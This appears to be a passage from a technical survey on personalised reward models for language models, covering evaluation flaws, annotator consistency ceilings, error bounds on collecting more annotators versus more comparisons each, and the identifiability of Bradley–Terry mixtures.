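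Judges can also disagree because two responses are about equally good. An annotator's choice between them may then be close to random, and the annotator's past choices would not help predict it. Selecting pairs on which annotators disagree with each other, but each makes the same choice when asked again, would isolate individual preference better. This would require several annotators per pair and repeated questions, and PRISM has neither.

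### What the pooled model was given

The apparent gain from personalisation depends as much on the pooled model as on the personal one. Rezk and colleagues trained two pooled models on PRISM. One computes the reward from the end of the response, as is usual, and scored 64.5 per cent. The other averages a reward over all tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) and scored 59.2 per cent. PReF, the personalised model, scored 62.7 per cent. It would therefore appear 3.5 points ahead in a paper that reported only the second pooled model, although it is 1.8 points behind the first.

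LoRe's results on Reddit TL;DR changed for a similar reason. With 100 comparisons per seen annotator, LoRe's published score for new annotators was 66.2, which was 6.2 points above the pooled model's 60.0. In *One Adapts to Any*, LoRe scored 68.6 and the pooled model 67.8, gains of 2.4 and 7.8 points. The base reward model, which needs no training on this data, also scored higher, 62.6 instead of 57.3. A wrong reward direction could have lowered the original base score, but so could other differences between the two studies.

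In an extreme case from the tests by Ma and colleagues, fine-tuning left the pooled model worse than an ordinary reward model. On questions about lifestyle and personal development, the fine-tuned pooled model scored 57.5 per cent, while InternLM2-7B, a general reward model with no fine-tuning and no information about the user, scored 71.7. VPL scored 67.3, an apparent gain of almost ten points over the pooled model but still less than InternLM2-7B. VPL could not have learned from a user's earlier comparisons, because the benchmark has only one comparison per user.

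### Prompts and responses on both sides of the split

A model can also predict a new annotator's choice by memorizing another annotator's choice on the same pair of responses. In Eldagla and colleagues' synthetic data, all 60 annotators judged responses from one pool, so splitting the data by comparison would have put the same responses in both the training and test sets. To avoid this, they held out whole prompts with all their responses. A base model that hasn't been trained on annotators' choices can't benefit from memorization, so it is a poor baseline when the two sets share responses.

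The Reddit TL;DR split in *One Adapts to Any* lacks this protection. It divides each annotator's comparisons separately, so a post in one person's training half can appear in another's test half. Annotators in this dataset judged some of the same pairs, which let researchers measure their agreement with the majority. The overlap probably has little effect, since training uses at most 3,000 comparisons and the test sets contain tens of thousands. It would also help the pooled model, which can memorize a popular choice as easily as a personal model can.

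Shared responses matter more when a personal model can memorise more, as LoRe could on Community Alignment. Holding out annotators and prompts at the same time removes both shortcuts. Any remaining gain would have to come from information in the new annotator's history that helps predict their preferences on unfamiliar text.

### Accuracy without a log score

*One Adapts to Any* measures performance only by accuracy, averaged so that each annotator counts equally. Its 0.7-point lead over the pooled model on PRISM doesn't show whether predicted probabilities improved a lot or not at all, because one measure can improve without the other. In Raj's experiment, personal slopes improved the log score but left accuracy unchanged.

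The control in which Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences in PRISM's features shows that accuracy can reveal little about how strong a preference is. Accuracy was 82.7 per cent with the weaker preference and 82.6 per cent with one eight times as strong. Even the weaker preference decided nearly every choice that it could decide at any strength, so strengthening it changed almost no choices. A log score could have detected the difference.

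Accuracy also poorly predicts what a language model will write. In the test with researchers' titles, Rezk and colleagues used reward models to steer a 3-billion-parameter language model while it wrote. The pooled reward model was 85.0 per cent accurate and LoRe 65.6 per cent, but the titles written with each scored 45.1 out of 100 for words shared with the researchers' real titles, compared with 44.9 without any reward model. The steering had hardly any effect, so the test can't be used to distinguish a good reward model from a bad one, though it does suggest that a gain in accuracy may make no difference to the user.

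Hess and van Cranenburgh's argument implies that tests should also include a fitted mixture's log score on single choices without a history, alongside its fit to whole histories. None of the tests discussed in this section includes this score. Eldagla and colleagues come closest when they switch off RBD's personal terms, but this gives the predictions of one average annotator rather than an average over many annotators' predictions.

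### How much of the disagreement is stable

Even a perfect personal model can't predict a choice that the annotator would make differently on another day. The usual check is to ask the same question twice. Suppose that on a given pair an annotator picks their favoured response with probability $p$, which is at least 0.5, and that the second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. They then repeat their choice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Let $s$ be the average of this repeat rate over all pairs and $a$ the average of $p$, which is the highest accuracy any model of this person could reach. Then

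$$s \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2s-1}}{2}.$$

The ceiling equals $s$ when the annotator is certain about some pairs and chooses at random on the rest. It reaches the upper limit when they are equally unsure about every pair. For someone who repeats 80 per cent of their choices, the ceiling on prediction accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 80 to 89 per cent. A repeat rate of 90 per cent gives a ceiling between 90 and 95 per cent.

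This affects the estimate in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that personal models could gain 3 to 9 points on Reddit TL;DR. The estimate assumes that human consistency is at most 90 per cent. If that 90 per cent is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again, the possible gain could be as large as 14 points for the annotator who agreed least with the majority. But the 90 per cent figure came from surveys on other subjects, since neither Reddit TL;DR nor PRISM has repeated questions.

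An accuracy of 65 per cent on PRISM is hard to interpret without knowing how often annotators would repeat their own choices. If they would repeat 90 per cent of them, pooled models are missing much that could be predicted, and some of it may be individual preference. If they would repeat only 65 per cent, the highest accuracy any model could reach is between 65 and 77 per cent, and a pooled model may already be close to it.

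*One Adapts to Any* reports that accuracy falls below chance for the tenth of PRISM annotators whom each model predicts worst. It treats them as having unusual preferences that are hard to learn, and its training method gives them extra weight. But when each person has only a few test comparisons, some will score badly by luck, so low scores alone don't show that a person's preferences are unusual. The table compares Meta Reward Modeling's results for new annotators with a simple calculation that assumes ten test comparisons per person and a 65 per cent chance of predicting each one correctly.

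| Annotators | Reported accuracy (%) | Expected by luck alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| Worst fifth | 43.9 | 43.7 |
| Worst half | 53.2 | 52.8 |

The match is close, but it assumes ten comparisons per person. With fifteen, chance alone would give the worst tenth of annotators an accuracy of about 43 per cent, so the reported 37.9 could partly reflect real differences between annotators. Giving the low scorers extra weight in training raised overall accuracy for new annotators by only 0.4 points, about what one would expect if most of the low scores were due to chance.

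Another check is to fit a person's preferences twice, on different parts of their history. Eldagla and colleagues did this on Community Alignment with five splits of the data. The personal directions from different splits had an average cosine similarity of 0.865, exactly the same as the population direction, so the stability came from what annotators share. However, RBD's penalty keeps personal directions close to the population's, which could hide a weak but stable taste. Comparing only each person's deviations from the population direction across splits would be a sharper test, and asking some annotators the same questions twice would be better still.

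## Whether to collect more annotators or more comparisons from each

A developer who can collect 10,000 comparisons could get one from each of 10,000 annotators or a hundred from each of 100. An error bound for reward models favours the larger group. But a mixture model can learn how one person's choices are related only from annotators who have made several.

### The error bound

Barreto and colleagues draw $m$ annotators at random from the population and collect $n$ comparisons from each. A model's loss on a comparison is minus the log probability it gave to the annotator's choice, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average loss on the collected comparisons will differ somewhat from the average over the whole population. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is no larger than

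$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across comparisons by the same annotator, averaged over annotators. $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss across annotators. Comparisons by the same annotator are not independent, so the proof uses each annotator's average loss over $n$ comparisons, which has variance $V_{\text{within}}/n + V_{\text{between}}$.

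As $n$ grows, $V_{\text{within}}/n$ shrinks to nothing but $V_{\text{between}}$ stays. The bound therefore levels off at a floor, and only more annotators can lower it. For a fixed budget of $k = mn$ comparisons and a large number of annotators, the bound is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2g\,(V_{\text{within}} + n\,V_{\text{between}})}{k}}.$$

Each further comparison per annotator adds another $V_{\text{between}}$ to the numerator, so the bound is smallest at $n = 1$.

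As an invented example, let $V_{\text{within}}$ be 0.04, $V_{\text{between}}$ 0.01 and $\delta$ 0.05.

| Annotators | Comparisons from each | Total comparisons | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |

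With 100 annotators, the bound cannot fall below 0.042, however many comparisons each one makes. They need 10,000 comparisons to bring it to 0.043, while 1,000 annotators who make one comparison each bring it to 0.020.

$V_{\text{between}}$ is large when a model fits some annotators well and others badly, as a pooled model does when it follows a majority. It does not measure disagreement between annotators. For the two equally common types who pick option A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a pooled model predicts 0.5 for everybody and has the same loss on every choice, so $V_{\text{between}}$ is zero even though the types want opposite things.

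The advice to ask everybody once also assumes that a new annotator costs no more than another comparison from an old one. Suppose that recruiting and training an annotator costs as much as $c$ comparisons. Minimising the same approximate bound for a fixed total cost then gives

$$n = \sqrt{c\,V_{\text{within}}/V_{\text{between}}}.$$

With the variances above and $c = 10$, the best number of comparisons per annotator is about six. If $V_{\text{between}}$ were a hundred times smaller, it would be about 63. Barreto and colleagues don't include such costs, though they accept that recruiting many people for a few comparisons each may not be feasible.

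The formula holds for a model chosen before seeing the data. For a model fitted to the data, Barreto and colleagues bound how far its loss exceeds that of the best available model. That bound contains the same kinds of variance, but $g$ also grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models the developer could have fitted. Letting preferences differ between annotators increases that number. If everyone had the same preferences, allowing for differences would bring no benefit and would generally raise the bound.

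### What one comparison per annotator leaves out

Collecting only one comparison from each annotator ($n = 1$) would ruin the reward-feature model that Barreto and colleagues propose. Each annotator has their own unconstrained weights, so the developer could fit any single comparison perfectly with almost any features, and training would give no reason to prefer the features on which people differ. In the theory, the same annotator can be drawn more than once, so people in a small population would still provide several comparisons each, but among millions of potential annotators, hardly anyone would be drawn twice.

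Asking about more pairs of responses doesn't make up for not knowing which choices came from the same annotator. Saravanan and colleagues extend their result on anonymous choices from one pair to any number of pairs. If two populations have the same average preference on every pair, their anonymous comparisons have the same distribution, however many the developer collects. This holds when disagreement can take any form on each pair. In a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each type's rewards must fit all the pairs at once, and this restriction can make the types identifiable.

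Comparisons of responses to a single prompt can identify a mixture only if they give at least as many probabilities as the mixture has unknowns. Comparing every pair among $N$ responses gives $N(N-1)/2$ probabilities. A mixture of two types has $2N-1$ unknowns, which are $N-1$ reward differences for each type and the share of annotators who belong to the first type. With four responses there are six probabilities for seven unknowns, so many different mixtures fit equally well. With five responses there are ten probabilities for nine unknowns. Five types would need at least eleven responses. A dataset with two responses per prompt gives one probability per prompt, so a mixture reward model has to rely on features that link the rewards for different prompts.

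Even with enough equations, the solution may not be unique. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) proves that mixtures of two Bradley–Terry models are generically identifiable, meaning that the pairwise probabilities determine the types and their shares except in a vanishingly small set of special cases. In one such case, the two types have identical rewards, so any shares fit. When the rewards are nearly identical, the shares are identifiable in principle, but estimating them takes an enormous sample. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call these mixtures notoriously difficult to analyse. They also leave out models in which the people making the comparisons differ, because much of the statistical theory is unresolved.

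The travel data show how weak this identification can be. Hess and van Cranenburgh fitted their mixtures to about 7,600 trips in each run. When they treated each trip as a separate person's choice, the likelihood of the flexible mixed logit had several local maxima, so they had to fit the model several times and keep the best result. Even with artificial data generated from a correctly specified mixed logit, the estimates of how much tastes varied were noisy.

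Identifying the types also doesn't show that each type is a distinct group of people. As with MiCRo's router, annotators who switched between reward functions would produce the same anonymous data. Updating the mixture on a new annotator's history helps only if people keep the same reward function from one comparison to the next, and the developer can test this only with annotators who make at least two comparisons.

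Two comparisons from each annotator may not be enough. Sequences of up to three choices can't distinguish the population of two types from one in which 32 per cent of people always pick A, 32 per cent always pick B and 36 per cent toss a coin. In both, one choice is A half the time, two choices are both A 41 per cent of the time, and three are all A 36.5 per cent of the time. But after three choices of A, the chance of a fourth is 0.90 in the population of two types and 0.94 in the other.

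This gives a minimum training history of $h+1$ comparisons per annotator, because a forecast made after $h$ observed choices depends on how often each sequence of $h+1$ choices occurs. With shorter histories, the forecast depends partly on the assumed form of the mixture. Annotators would also rarely answer the same question repeatedly as they do in this example, so the forecast still requires the assumption that the same preferences underlie answers to different questions.

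A few comparisons from each annotator can be enough for other purposes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* aims to train one language model to maximise the average reward across types of annotator. Anonymous comparisons can't identify that average, but an approximate correction only requires pairing each comparison with a second one by the same person. An exact method needs every type's answer to every comparison and learns only from those on which all types agree.

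### Longer sequences in the travel data

In the travel data, extra comparisons from the same people made some predictions worse, whereas in the error bound they eventually stop helping but never do harm. Hess and van Cranenburgh shortened each person's record to the last 2, 5, 10 or 15 trips before the test trips and refitted the plain logit, the mixed logit and the latent class model each time. They kept the people, the test trips and the form of the models the same.

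As records grew longer, choice consistency per trip rose steeply, the maximum gain from taste differences in predicting single trips fell, and the loss from panel estimation rose. Between two trips per person and the full record (a median of 23 trips), this loss rose from 0.009 to 0.032 nats per trip for the mixed logit and from 0.006 to 0.038 for the latent class model. The usable part of the fit gain therefore shrank in all five runs. It became negative between 10 and 15 trips for the mixed logit, and between 15 trips and the full record for the latent class model.

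The change came sooner for new travellers than in the training data. With two trips per training person, the mixed logit gave new travellers' actual choices an average probability 0.008 higher than the plain logit did. With five or more trips, its average was lower than the plain logit's, and the gap reached 0.039 with the full record. Average probability favours confident models, which may partly explain the earlier change.

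The loss would increase by some amount even if the mixed logit were correct, because Hess and van Cranenburgh measured it on the same trips they used to fit the single-choice estimates. To see how much, they ran their simulation from a correct mixed logit with ten trips per person as well as with full records.

| Loss from panel estimation, nats per trip | Ten trips each | Full record | Increase |
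|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data from a correct model | 0.0035 | 0.0046 | 0.0011 |
| Real trips | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.012 |

A correct model would produce about a tenth of the increase. Hess and van Cranenburgh attribute the rest to wrong assumptions about how tastes vary. With ten trips per person, the usable part was still positive, but the loss was already almost six times what a correct model would produce. A positive usable part therefore does not prove that the mixture is right.

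The experiment is only a limited guide to collecting data. The number of people stayed at about 300, so shorter records also meant less data, and the two-trip models had only about 600 trips to learn from. Hess and van Cranenburgh call the two-trip result the least reliable. They did not test whether 3,000 people with two trips each would have been better than 300 with twenty.

The harm also came from how they fitted the mixture, not from the long records. The mixed logit predicted new travellers' choices slightly better than the plain logit did when it was fitted to the same full records one trip at a time. The error bound doesn't conflict with this result, because it concerns the average loss on single comparisons, not the panel likelihood. A developer with long histories can fit the mixture twice, once on single choices to predict annotators without a history and once on whole sequences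 to predict those with one.

### Bounds and experiments for personal reward models

For seen annotators, Chen and colleagues have a bound that favours longer histories. With $D$ features, $K$ prototypes, $m$ annotators and $n$ comparisons from each, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess error of PAL's simplified model is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + KD}{mn} + \frac{K}{n}}.$$

For a fixed budget of $mn$ comparisons, the part that contains $D$ stays the same, and $K/n$ falls as each annotator supplies more comparisons. It is therefore better to collect more comparisons from each annotator when the aim is to predict the annotators in the training data, which reverses the earlier advice to ask everybody once.

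The bound for new annotators is the sum of two parts. One falls only as the number of annotators, $m$, grows, and the other falls only as the number of comparisons from each, $n$, grows. The new annotator is also assumed to supply $n$ comparisons. For a given budget, the sum is smallest when $m$ and $n$ are both proportional to the square root of the budget, so if the budget quadruples, the number of annotators and the number of comparisons from each should both double.

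Chen and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons in simulations. More comparisons per seen annotator raised accuracy and made it easier to recover the true number of prototypes, as expected from the identification argument. The model needed about 40 comparisons from each new annotator to predict their preferences about as well as those of seen annotators. With the artificial length preferences in Reddit TL;DR, 20 were enough.

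Barreto and colleagues trained their model on 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 simulated annotators and tested it on 500 new ones. As the number of training annotators rose, accuracy improved for new annotators but tended to fall for those in training, because the model had more people to fit. But Barreto and colleagues also lengthened training so that each annotator contributed about the same number of comparisons, so the total number of comparisons grew about fivefold too. The experiment therefore shows that adding annotators and comparisons together improves accuracy for new annotators, but not whether adding annotators would help if the total number of comparisons were fixed.

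Training also used far more than the one comparison per annotator ($n = 1$) that their bound recommends. In their standard setting of 60 annotators, it ran for 6,000 steps of 32 comparisons, or about 3,200 comparisons per annotator.

They separately varied the number of comparisons from each new annotator. Accuracy was 54.8 per cent after one comparison, 58.9 after five, 70.5 after ten, 76.6 after thirty and 79.0 after ninety, so most of the gain came within the first thirty. These annotators had fixed tastes on 13 features and never chose at random, so real annotators would probably need more comparisons to reach the same share of their maximum possible accuracy.

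Evidence from real annotators is more limited. In the Reddit TL;DR test by Bose and colleagues, longer training histories helped the pooled model more than LoRe, so the extra comparisons mainly helped the models learn preferences that annotators shared. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal terms even for the annotators with the longest histories, which suggests that longer histories don't help a model that can't find stable differences between annotators.

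### Designs for the three prediction tasks

To predict further comparisons by annotators already in the training data, a developer should collect a long history from each person whose choices it needs to predict. In the travel data, the benefit of a person's own history levelled off at around twenty choices. Annotators judge more varied material than commuters do, so a model may need longer histories from them, provided their preferences are stable enough to learn.

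To predict the preferences of new annotators who have no history, the developer should recruit as many training annotators as possible, ask each for a few comparisons and fit the mixture to single choices. Who the training annotators are also matters, because the error bound assumes that they are drawn at random from the population the model will serve. When Barreto and colleagues drew them from a population with a different mix of likes and dislikes, predictions for new annotators got worse, much more so for the pooled model than for the one that adapted to each person.

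Predicting new annotators' preferences from a few of their comparisons calls for training data with many annotators and several comparisons from each. If the model will see ten comparisons before it predicts, each training annotator should make at least eleven. Barreto and colleagues' bound covers this task if the developer trains the same way, fitting each annotator's weights to some comparisons and measuring the loss on others. The ten comparisons used for fitting are then a fixed requirement for each annotator, like recruitment. With the invented variances above, the best design would add about six comparisons for measuring the loss, making about sixteen per annotator. A budget of 10,000 comparisons would then cover 625 annotators.

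A few comparisons from an annotator can be more useful if they are chosen well. The statisticians' survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that choose comparisons by how much they would reveal about the reward. In a Bradley–Terry model, this information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that one response is preferred to the other. A comparison with $p = 0.95$ provides about a fifth as much information as an evenly balanced one with the same difference in features.

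The developer should ask a new annotator about pairs on which the reward functions confidently disagree, because only those answers help to show which reward functions fit the annotator. A prediction of 0.5 isn't enough to identify these pairs, since a mixture predicts 0.5 both when half the population strongly prefers each response and when everyone is indifferent. Most of the methods in the survey that also choose whom to ask treat annotators as more or less reliable judges of one shared reward, so they would need changing before they could choose annotators based on differences in taste.
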